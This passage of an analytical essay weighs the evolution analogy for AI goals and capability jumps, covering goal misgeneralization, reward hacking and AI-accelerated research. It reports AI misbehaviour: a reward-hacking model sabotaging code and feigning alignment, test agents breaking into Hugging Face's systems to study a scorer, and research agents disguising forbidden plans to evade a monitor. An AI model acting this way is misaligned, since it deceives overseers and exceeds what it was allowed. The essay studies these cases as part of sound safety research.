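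A language model's training text, by contrast, is full of instructions, promises and complaints about people who follow the letter of a request and ignore the point. By the time developers start to reward the model for being helpful, it can probably represent what they want, so the reward can strengthen a concept the model already has. If humans were almost certain not to learn genetic fitness as a goal because they had no concept of it, and language models have the concept they need, then the human case is weak evidence about language models. Pope applies the same reasoning to the jump in human capabilities.

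One reply is that ancestral humans did have concepts close to fitness, such as the number of their descendants and the power of their family, and that many people value these things. I think this helps the critics on balance, because it suggests that selection had some success in making people value things close to fitness where they had concepts for them.

The more serious reply is that a model that can represent what its trainers want can also represent what they will score highly. The two usually coincide, but where they differ, training rewards what scores highly. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, warns that models "may optimize for appearing aligned rather than being aligned," which a system with no concept of its trainers could not do. Such concepts therefore make it possible for a model to learn either the intended goal or a particularly troublesome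 wrong one, and the argument so far doesn't show which training will favor. This difference weakens the analogy with evolution, but it doesn't show that training rarely produces wrong goals.

### A new learner or an old system in a new place

In the notation above, goal misgeneralization in a network involves a fixed $w$ and a new $e$. Pope objects that an ancestral person, $L(g,e_{\text{old}})$, and a modern person, $L(g,e_{\text{new}})$, are two different minds produced by separate training runs. A closer human counterpart to a deployed network would be an adult who grew up in a foraging band and then moved to a city. We can infer little about that adult from contraceptive use among people born in cities.

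It isn't clear which way this biases the human record. A fresh learner has more chances to acquire new goals, which would make humans look worse than a fixed system. But a fresh learner can also adapt, as people do when they see that sugar damages their teeth and eat less of it.

Defenders of the comparison can answer that the genome, $g$, was trained in the old surroundings and is now deployed in modern life. For example, the circuits that make sugar pleasant evolved when sugar was scarce, and they still operate in people who live next to supermarkets.

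The reply works, but it changes what kind of failure the human case is. It looks like misgeneralization at the level of the genome, but at the level of the person, the learning went as it should. People came to like what their reward circuits rewarded, and the fault lies in the circuits, which is closer to a badly specified reward. AI developers can reproduce this pattern if they use an old reward model to train a new system on new kinds of task, because they then have an old reward, a new learner and new surroundings, as in the human case. So Pope's distinction rules out using the human example as a case of a finished mind going astray, but not as a case of a badly specified reward.

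### The coin at the end of the level

Experimenters can freeze a network's weights and then change its surroundings, the test that human history doesn't provide. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other hazards to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the hazards and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

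This is goal misgeneralization, not a badly specified reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by the agent's score. An agent with a badly specified reward does something unintended and still scores highly, whereas an agent whose goal misgeneralizes scores poorly on the reward it was trained on.

A low score could also mean that the agent has become incompetent, so their definition adds a condition. The agent's path must be more probable if the agent is pursuing some reward, possibly the wrong one, than if it is following a fixed rule that maps each observation to a move. They tested this on paths they had constructed in a small grid. Paths that went efficiently to the wrong square had a probability above 0.99 of being goal-directed, while the path of a policy that got lost had a probability of 0.07.

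How often an agent picks up the coin is a misleading measure of whether it has learned to seek the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, reports that a baseline agent, meant to represent one that ignores the coin, got it 55.50 percent of the time because the coin is often in the way. The standard agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, and even that could be explained by learning to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends.

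It is also unclear whether the agent had one goal. Its network had one part that chose moves and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, although the estimate had peaked just before the wall. The part that estimated reward had learned to value the wall, while the part that chose moves had learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues also say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization, so the agent may not have been planning at all.

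They found similar failures in other games:

- An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent that had trained on reaching a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and chose the gem 89 percent of the time.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half were useless.

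The agent that collected keys is the closest parallel to a human with a taste for sugar. Keys were scarce and useful in training, and the agent kept collecting them when they were no longer scarce.

All of this makes the two rates look closer. Langosco and colleagues draw the parallel themselves, and suggest that agents tend to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that bring reward more often. This could be true of both evolution and gradient descent.

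The repairs make the rates look further apart. Goal generalization improved greatly when just 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that agents coped with coins anywhere in the level if the training coins had been spread over the rightmost 20 percent. In the follow-up, an agent learned to go for the coin by continuing to train in the new levels without any information about reward. Small changes aren't always enough, though. In the maze, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

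We shouldn't use these experiments to estimate how often training produces a wrong goal. The researchers built games in which a wrong goal fitted the training data perfectly, to see whether a system could learn it. Systems can, which matters to anyone who suspected that training never goes wrong in this way. But moving a few coins took the failure rate from high to low, so runs with and without the moved coins aren't exchangeable, and neural networks have no single failure rate unless we specify how the developers chose the data.

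### What developers can catch

Natural selection has no equivalent of moving the coin. Developers can test a system in unusual conditions before anyone relies on it, but selection acts only in environments where organisms already live. Selection does continue in modern conditions, and if a strong desire for children is partly heritable, contraception may make that desire more common over many generations.

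The effect on the rate depends on how many bad goals they catch. Suppose that a fraction $\theta$ of training runs produce a bad goal, and that tests expose a bad goal with probability $d$ and never reject a good one. Developers start a fresh run whenever a system fails. The fraction of released systems with a bad goal is then

$$\frac{\theta(1-d)}{1-\theta d}.$$

If $\theta$ is 2/3 and the tests catch nine bad goals in ten, one released system in six has a bad goal. If the tests catch half, the share is one in two, and if they catch none, it is two in three. Evolution and training could thus produce bad goals at the same rate per run and differ fourfold in the share of released systems that have them. A forecaster has to decide whether to forecast the rate per run or the rate among released systems.

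The formula's weak point is that it assumes a fresh run. Developers often keep the existing system and train it against the failure they found, which may remove the goal or only the signs of it. If only the signs are removed, $d$ falls for every later test. *AI Deception* describes countermeasures as a selection pressure that leads models toward more covert deception. If so, retraining makes AI development more like evolution, with the developers' tests as the environment.

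Developers also write the training criterion, and may write it badly. This mistake has no equivalent in evolution, because nobody intended anything by evolution's criterion. Two recent cases suggest that badly written criteria are a large part of the problem with current systems.

### Agents that pursue the score

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend. The researchers gave a pretrained language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating, and it learned to cheat, as expected.

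Unexpectedly, the model also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than it was. When it worked on the study's own code, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent. One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other misbehavior.

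The cheating shows that the reward was badly specified, because the model scored well by doing what nobody wanted. The spread is a failure of generalization, but not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the model wasn't doing what its developers intended in training either.

A bad outcome in training seems to bring the two rates closer, but the remedy suggests a mechanism that evolution lacks. If permission to cheat stops the spread, then the spread depends on what the model associates with cheating. The model presumably learned those associations from human text, where people who cheat often lie too. The result is a reason to expect more trouble from training, but hardly a reason to use evolution to predict it. The researchers also picked tasks that they knew were open to cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

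The other case was an accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written and done. They conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer," not by a wish to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. In a summary published the next day, Greenblatt adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

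The incident bears directly on the argument about concepts, because the agents could represent what the people in charge wanted and still joined the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, they recognized that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

Humans know about genetic fitness and mostly don't care about it, but the agents in this incident appear to have cared a great deal about their score. If their training also rewarded high scores, they had a learned goal close to the selection criterion, and their human counterparts would be people who pay to donate to sperm banks. That is closer to a match than a miss, so it moves the rates at which evolution and training produce goals that miss the criterion further apart. However, a system can be dangerous because its goal matches the criterion. Bengio and colleagues use the term reward tampering for an AI that takes control of the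 mechanism that rewards it, and they cite a result that tampering combined with self-preservation is the best strategy for maximizing reward, where feasible.

The agents' behavior doesn't quite fit that description either. In a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) reports that agents often helped one another when this did nothing for their own task, and that several ended their own runs early so that the group could learn something. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do this unless it had given up on passing. Wijk and colleagues did find that agents which believed they had already spoiled their chances sometimes took such risks for the others. But Cotra describes a more general eagerness to help, which looks like a further goal that nobody chose.

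Whether the incident shows a badly specified reward or goal misgeneralization depends on what the agents' training had rewarded, which outsiders don't know. If earlier training rewarded smaller cheats of the same kind, the reward was badly specified. If it never did, the agents applied a habit of passing tests to a new situation, where it led to new behavior. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI itself said agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, which makes the first explanation more plausible but doesn't establish it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask this question, including whether anyone can trace such behavior to specific training runs that reinforced it. Until someone does, I would leave the incident unclassified. We also know about the incident because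 it went wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often agents behave like this.

### Repairing failures that can be measured

The best evidence that developers can lower the rate comes from an attempt to automate the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known problems to fix, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model with roughly two to seven billion weights. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one processor and get a score. It could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

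The score came from three to five benchmarks per problem. For each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved,

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b-\text{baseline}_b},$$

and then took the geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. A method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions didn't count.

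For all ten problems, the leading method also improved behavior on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up when another AI system probed the models in open-ended conversations. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result didn't generalize. The coin example showed the same problem, since there are many ways to do well on a single test.

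Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that the researchers had addressed, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favors the agents because they could revise their methods while the humans could not, and because the agents' best result was the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

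In a separate trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had already received some alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

This study shows that developers can change a known bad behavior quickly and that the change holds in conditions they didn't train for. It doesn't show goal misgeneralization or a badly specified reward in the models being corrected. The speed of the change makes training's rate less like evolution's, but how much less depends on what the benchmarks measure. They record behavior, and a model that has stopped flattering people on five different tests may still have whatever made it flatter them. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive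 further training on other tasks.

The repairers had some of the same trouble. A monitoring system flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by luck. In others, it had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the flagged methods were in the reported results, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

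All ten problems had public benchmarks before the study began. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider research that has no such measure and whose quality people find hard to judge. They argue that even AI researchers that aren't sabotaging anything could produce convincing work with critical errors that neither they nor the humans notice, and that developers would then release a misaligned system believing they had fixed it. In the formula for released systems, this is a bad goal with $d$ close to zero, and retraining doesn't lower the rate. A forecaster could reasonably expect a low rate for failures that developers know how to measure and keep a separate, much less certain estimate for the rest. The human case has more weight in the second estimate because there are so few training cases to set against it.

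## Do the differences matter for sudden jumps in capability?

The sharp left turn combines three claims about AI. Capabilities will rise very fast, they will become general across many fields at once, and the methods that kept the systems aligned will stop working at the same moment. People often argue for one of these claims and conclude another. A forecaster who gave each claim a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, would give all three together a 12.5% chance. If evidence of fast progress raised the first probability to 90%, the combined probability would rise only to about 23%, because that evidence has no bearing on the other two claims.

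In human history, fast progress and generality appeared at about the same time, at least on an evolutionary timescale. Whether training will repeat this depends on what caused it, and most of the debate is about Pope's explanation.

### Pope's account of the human jump

Animals of most species learn throughout their lives, and the brains of one generation together make many billions of small adjustments. Almost everything the animals learn is lost when they die. The next generation inherits only a slightly different mix of genes, so the species advances by one small genetic step per generation, however much its members learned.

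Humans changed this by passing on part of what they had learned, which gave their children better material to learn from. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope estimates how much difference that made. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes

$$2\times 60\times 60\times 24\times 365\times 20\approx 1.26\times 10^{9}$$

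updates, or roughly 1.2 billion. If culture preserves just one part in 10,000 of this, it keeps about 126,000 updates for each genetic step. Pope rounds the result to 100,000. He considers it conservative, because a brain probably accumulates more from one update than evolution does from one generation.

On this account, human brains improved smoothly rather than suddenly, but the improvement hardly mattered while what each individual learned was lost at death. When knowledge began to accumulate across generations, a huge capacity for learning that had always been there came into use.

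Pope likewise argues that humans became capable in many fields because successive generations collected and improved the knowledge in each. He therefore sees no reason to expect an AI to become general suddenly unless its training data expands to match.

### Does training have an unused reserve?

Pope argues that AI developers already avoid evolution's waste because they make the best use of their computing power by training one large model, rather than training millions of tiny ones and deleting each of them. Researchers have tried two-level optimization, but giving most of the work to the inner process has not proved worthwhile. One such method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times more computing power in its inner loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of that.

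Developers do waste something, since they train each new flagship model from scratch. But each one also uses much more computing power than the last. If every run uses $k$ times as much as the run before it, all the earlier runs together add up to

$$\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{k^2}+\frac{1}{k^3}+\dots=\frac{1}{k-1}$$

of the current one. That is 11 percent if $k$ is 10 and 50 percent if $k$ is 3. Even if developers could recover all of it perfectly, they would gain far less than the factor of 100,000 that Pope attributes to culture.

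This argument is convincing for training runs, but models also do a great deal of work after training. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit suggests explaining something new to GPT-4 and then asking about it in a new chat, where the model no longer has the information. Whatever a model works out in a conversation is lost unless developers save the text and train on it. This loss is the closest thing in AI to an animal dying with what it has learned, and Pope's comparison of training runs leaves it out. Kulveit doesn't estimate how much capability is lost this way, so we can't say whether the amount is large or trivial.

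### Did culture really work like that?

Kulveit's main objection is that animals had ways to pass on more than genes long before humans did. Parents teach, offspring imitate, and young beavers inherit dams. In some areas of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees the same thing done, which looks very useful for imitation. If passing on knowledge offered such large gains, and evolution had already found ways to do it, it is suspicious that other species didn't make those gains.

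Pope's numbers strengthen this objection. With 1.26 billion updates per lifetime, culture would keep pace with genes even if only about one part in a billion of what each generation learned survived. Many animals that learn from their parents presumably pass on more than that, yet none of them has built a civilization. So fast learning and some transmission between generations can't fully explain why humans did.

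A simple model suggests what else might matter. Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction $r$ of everything the previous one knew and adds one unit of its own. Its knowledge then settles at

$$1+r+r^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

This is 2 units if $r$ is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. When $r$ reaches 1, there is no limit. Transmission could therefore improve smoothly for a very long time with little effect, and then a slight further improvement could have a very large effect. A commenter on Kulveit's post similarly argues that civilization could not begin until people passed on enough to outweigh what was lost at each death. Another commenter says that Neanderthals' stone tools did not advance in about 500,000 years, which is what we would expect of a species stuck below the threshold.

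The model supports Pope's account of the history but somewhat weakens his conclusion, because AI systems could have a threshold like this too, just as animals that die do, if they keep some of what they discover and lose or corrupt the rest.

Kulveit prefers a different history, in which the crucial event was the start of a second evolutionary process. Ideas began to spread from brain to brain, and once an idea produced more than one copy of itself on average, culture could evolve. This process ran much faster than genetic evolution and in many brains at once, and it led to language, trade and the use of fire.

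He illustrates how abrupt such a start could be with a fantasy world in which anyone who repeats a particular 128-bit string can cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50 percent. People there might have been able to memorize and teach the string long before anyone stumbled on it. The jump would then come from the discovery, without any gradual increase in how much they could pass on.

Kulveit argues that we don't know whether this happened, and that living humans are poor evidence because they have evolved alongside culture for about ten thousand generations. Human children absorb far more knowledge than young chimpanzees do, but that ability could be a result of culture rather than its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas differ greatly from modern wolves, but this doesn't show that their wild ancestors had a latent harmlessness.

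Pope has argued that additional conditions would make no difference, because if the human jump needed a reserve of unused learning, then AI development lacks that reserve and won't repeat the jump, whatever else the jump needed. This is valid if the reserve was necessary, but it doesn't apply to the example of the spell, where the discovery is enough by itself.

Another commenter doubts that the emergence of our species was much of a jump. Early *Homo sapiens* lived about 300,000 years ago and had only a moderate advantage over other hominids. The commenter thinks the real change came with farming, which people invented separately in six places, starting about 12,000 years ago. Six inventions look more like many groups reaching a threshold than like one lucky find. But the groups had inherited much the same brains and some of the same culture, so they count as fewer than six independent cases.

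These doubts make the human jump somewhat stronger evidence for a general cause of jumps than Pope allows. He thinks the jump was almost bound to happen even without such a cause. With the probability of that set at 0.9, the jump raised the earlier forecaster's belief in a general cause only from 0.30 to 0.32. If the forecaster now gives equal weight to Pope's 0.9 and to 0.25, the belief rises to 0.43, still well short of confidence.

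### Other routes to fast progress

Pope accepts that AI capabilities could take off quickly in other ways. AI systems might contribute to AI research, and progress might speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do. They might also seek out training data that makes them more capable, for example by running and analyzing biology experiments much faster than people can. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly start using an optimizer many times faster than any used before. He also expects the gains to be less general, and he thinks developers can study both routes in existing systems.

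Mowshowitz replies in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that both routes closely resemble culture. AIs that improve other AIs are like people who work out how to train other people, and AIs that look for useful data are like parents and teachers preparing lessons. He also sees no reason for the gain to be small. An AI as good as a human researcher would work faster and run in many copies, so it might speed up research by orders of magnitude. Cultural transmission took tens of thousands of years, agriculture took millennia, industry took centuries and the information age took decades. He thinks a takeoff lasting a few years would fit that sequence, and calls it "a sharp enough left turn."

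The resemblance is good, but it tells us little about speed. Suppose that AI doubles the speed of research after 12 months of work, and that each further doubling takes $m$ times as much research as the one before. The $n$th doubling then takes

$$12\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)^{n-1}\text{ months}.$$

If $m$ is 1.5, the doublings take 12, 9 and 6.75 months and keep getting shorter, so in theory infinitely many of them fit into four years. If $m$ is 3, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing more and more of the work. We need evidence from AI research to estimate $m$ for machine learning, because knowing that culture took off doesn't help us do so.

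Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Pope in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach detailed lessons. But he argues that Pope's explanation of human progress covers only how people generate ideas and pass them on. Byrnes thinks it overlooks a bigger step, in which people select good ideas and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even if nobody gave them new data or marked their work. They could do this because they have a sense of whether an idea is coherent, and that sense improves with practice.

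When Byrnes wrote, public models could not do this to any significant degree. A person who realizes that a belief makes no sense can drop it permanently, but a model could revise it only within one conversation or when developers trained it again. Byrnes expects a future method to remove this limit. He also points out that humans kept advancing after they first began to pass on knowledge. People with essentially the same brains went from stone tools to nuclear weapons, and he expects the next 100,000 years to bring even stranger changes. An AI that learned this way might keep improving for a long time too. He guesses that the transition would be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years.

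Pope, quoted by Byrnes, answers that a system can learn by itself only where it is better at recognizing good work than at producing it. There, it can generate many attempts, keep the best and train on them. This is easy in chess, where the rules determine who won, and in formal proofs, which software can check. Law and military strategy lack such checks. Pope's reasoning suggests that AI would improve quickly in some fields and slowly in others. Byrnes thinks that human judgment works in any field and that AI will eventually acquire something similar. This possibility matters most for the claim that capabilities become general at once, since a system with good judgment in every field could start teaching itself in all of them.

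### How smooth has progress been?

By late 2026, forecasters had much direct evidence about AI progress. The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organization Epoch AI. The index combines scores from over three dozen benchmarks and includes only models with scores on at least four of them. Epoch AI reports that the best score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers began to focus on reinforcement learning and on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It also reports that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

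The index shows one change in the rate of progress, which almost doubled after human researchers introduced new training methods and then held steady. That is a large effect, but far smaller than a factor of 100,000.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In METR's original graph, from March 2025, the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the more recent doubling time is about four months. This growth is fast but not sudden, because the same proportional gain keeps recurring. Steady doubling is roughly a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale, which Epoch AI uses to test for acceleration.

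The graph could also have missed a jump. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A model that could do a day's work and one that could do a month's might both have scored near the top of the scale. In METR's next major update, in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

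METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for that update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays the main results as reported by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgment than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

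This is evidence against the claim that capabilities have already become general. It fits Pope's expectation that progress will be fastest on tasks with checkable answers. But it also fits Byrnes's view that AI has yet to acquire general judgment, so it doesn't settle which of them is right about what happens next. It would help to know whether judgment improves one field at a time or in many at once.

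Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even the speed is exaggerated, because benchmarks favor tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real research is messier. Naam finds that the length of real internal tasks at OpenAI that AI could complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph had predicted. If so, the exponential growth may hold for easily graded tasks but poorly predict progress on the work that would drive a takeoff.

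### A jump on one benchmark

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, look like a counterexample to steady progress. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. Less than six months later, in early September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

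A smooth rise in ability can produce a jump like this. Suppose that a model with capability $C$ solves tasks of difficulty $D$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}},$$

where $a$ sets how sharply success depends on capability. If $C$ rises steadily and the tasks are about equally hard, the score stays near zero for a long time, climbs quickly as $C$ passes $D$, and then levels off near 100 percent. An index built from many benchmarks stays smoother because their tasks differ in difficulty. As one benchmark reaches its ceiling, another is only beginning to move.

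The formula also lets us check how much of the jump steady progress could explain. Half a year of progress at Epoch AI's rate is 7 points. For a model's success rate on ARC-AGI-3 to rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent over those 7 points, its odds of success would have to more than double with every point, which is possible but steep. Models may also have improved at this type of game in particular, in which case part of the jump was a real but narrow improvement.

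A system's abilities can also jump when someone gives it a better harness, even though its weights stay the same. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. Measured by the odds of success, changing the harness raised the score by more than it had risen in the previous six months. This is a little like how culture made human brains more effective without redesigning them, but the jump happened on one benchmark and people designed the tools.

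A jump on one benchmark is thus weak evidence of a sudden rise across many capabilities, and even weaker evidence that capabilities have become general. If scores had jumped together on many unrelated benchmarks, the index would have jumped too. It has followed a straight line instead, which is good evidence against a broad jump so far, though only in abilities that benchmarks measure.

### AI that speeds up AI research

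AI seems to have started speeding up its own development. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) summarizes a report that METR published on November 5, after its staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to unreleased models and internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On a benchmark index, the speedup since October 2025 was 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

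Earlier estimates were lower. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5, from six weeks earlier, gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The document on Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR got a higher figure because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

These findings are compatible with Epoch AI's straight line, because Epoch AI follows the best public model from any company, while METR studied one company and could see its unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that one could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models make that hard to defend and suggest a faster pace instead. METR also cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look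 more impressive than it is.

Pope expected a kink around the time when AI contributes more to research than people do. A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic was approaching that point. If the old pace is 1, the new one is 1.9, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, which is 0.72, or 38 percent of the total. At the top of METR's range, a pace of 3, AI's share would be 53 percent. Adding the contributions of people and AI as if they were separate is crude, because Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that little of the research is fully autonomous.

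Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people, less than a year away. In the example of repeated doublings, he is betting that $m$ stays below 2. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't use the report to estimate $m$. A doubled pace makes fast progress more likely. This evidence comes from AI research itself, so a forecaster who has it needs evidence from evolution much less.

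The index is weaker evidence about generality. METR warns that it covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. AI could greatly accelerate the research that machines can check while people still decide which questions are worth asking.

### Would alignment fail at the same moment?

None of these measures of capability directly tests whether alignment methods will stop working. In Byrnes's account, people's own progress kept changing the conditions in which they acted, and nothing corrected their goals. An AI that changed its own circumstances as quickly might have the same problem. The argument applies even without a sudden jump, provided that the AI's capabilities change its situation faster than people can check what it is pursuing.

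Pope expects alignment methods to keep working if AI takes over AI research, because they have already kept working through many advances by human researchers. He lists eight alignment methods and eleven advances in capability, and doesn't expect any of the advances to conflict catastrophically with any of the methods. For example, developers could still train models on human feedback after learning to divide computing power better between model size and data. He allows that a new architecture might require some fixes to alignment methods, and that methods for reading a network's internal workings might not transfer at all. He is more worried about AI systems that choose their own training data, since models get their values largely from data.

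Mowshowitz objects that these successes all come from systems at similar levels of capability, and he expects the methods to fail only at much higher levels. Pope's list can't refute that. But Pope proposes a useful test in which researchers pick an alignment method and a capability advance at random, combine them, and measure whether the method becomes less effective. If larger advances made the methods lose more of their effectiveness, that would support the sharp left turn much more directly than anything in human prehistory.

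Alignment can also fail without a sudden jump in capability. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, in the middle of a period for which Epoch AI describes the capability trend as a straight line.

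## Do institutions, selective breeding and human learning belong in the class?

Evolution and neural network training are only two optimizers, too few to show how much optimizers vary. People in the debate have proposed at least three others: human institutions, selective breeding, and learning within a person's lifetime. Each resembles AI training more closely than wild evolution does in at least one way.

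We can compare these processes by asking what each one changes, by what criterion, and whether anyone checks the results and steps in. The table gives rough answers, with institutions split in two because a bonus scheme and a competitive market work differently.

| Candidate | What it changes | Criterion | Who supervises | What it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive schemes | The behavior of people who already have goals | A measured target, such as sales | Managers | How badly written criteria go wrong |
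| Competition between firms | Which firms and practices survive | Profit | Investors and regulators, loosely | Whether goals match the criterion |
| Selective breeding | Which animals reproduce | Traits the breeder picks | The breeder | Whether supervision improves results |
| Human learning | One person's brain | Inborn reward circuits | Parents and teachers, who cannot rewire the circuits | Learned goals and misgeneralization |

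Institutions, selective breeding and human learning don't help much in forecasting sudden gains in capability. Breeders have never produced a general intelligence, and no child suddenly becomes an expert in everything. The growth of institutions is part of the human jump in capability, so a forecaster who listed it separately would count one event twice.

### Institutions

Paying a firm's staff a bonus for sales changes what they do, while a market changes which firms exist by bankrupting some of them. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) points out that theories of incentives generally take people's preferences as given, while evolutionary theories try to explain how agents come to have their preferences.

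The case for including institutions starts with incentives that backfire in the same way they do in AI reward hacking. In 1975, Steven Kerr described how organizations often reward one behavior while hoping for another. A university may hope for good teaching but promote professors for their publications. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several parts, a strong incentive for one that is easy to measure can draw effort away from the others. If a school pays teachers for test scores, they have a reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out.

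But the bonus scheme did not give the staff their goals. A salesperson who books fake orders wanted money before joining the firm, and knows that the firm wants real customers. Evolution and gradient descent build the organism or model that has the goals. A gamed target is therefore good evidence of a bad criterion but poor evidence about the goals an optimizer produces, so incentive schemes don't belong in the class for predictions about inner alignment.

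This objection is weaker for language models than for networks that start with no knowledge. By the time developers reward a language model for completing tasks, it has already learned a lot about people and rules from human text, as a new employee has from life. The OpenAI agents that investigated their scorer behaved rather like staff who study how their bonus works. But training then changes the model's weights, while a bonus probably doesn't change most of an employee's desires.

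Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every situation, and practically all contracts are incomplete. In 2019, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield connected this problem to AI alignment. A developer who writes a reward is in much the same position as someone who hires a builder. The builder's contract won't list every wall that has to stay standing, but a builder who knocks down the wrong one will anger the client and may be taken to court.

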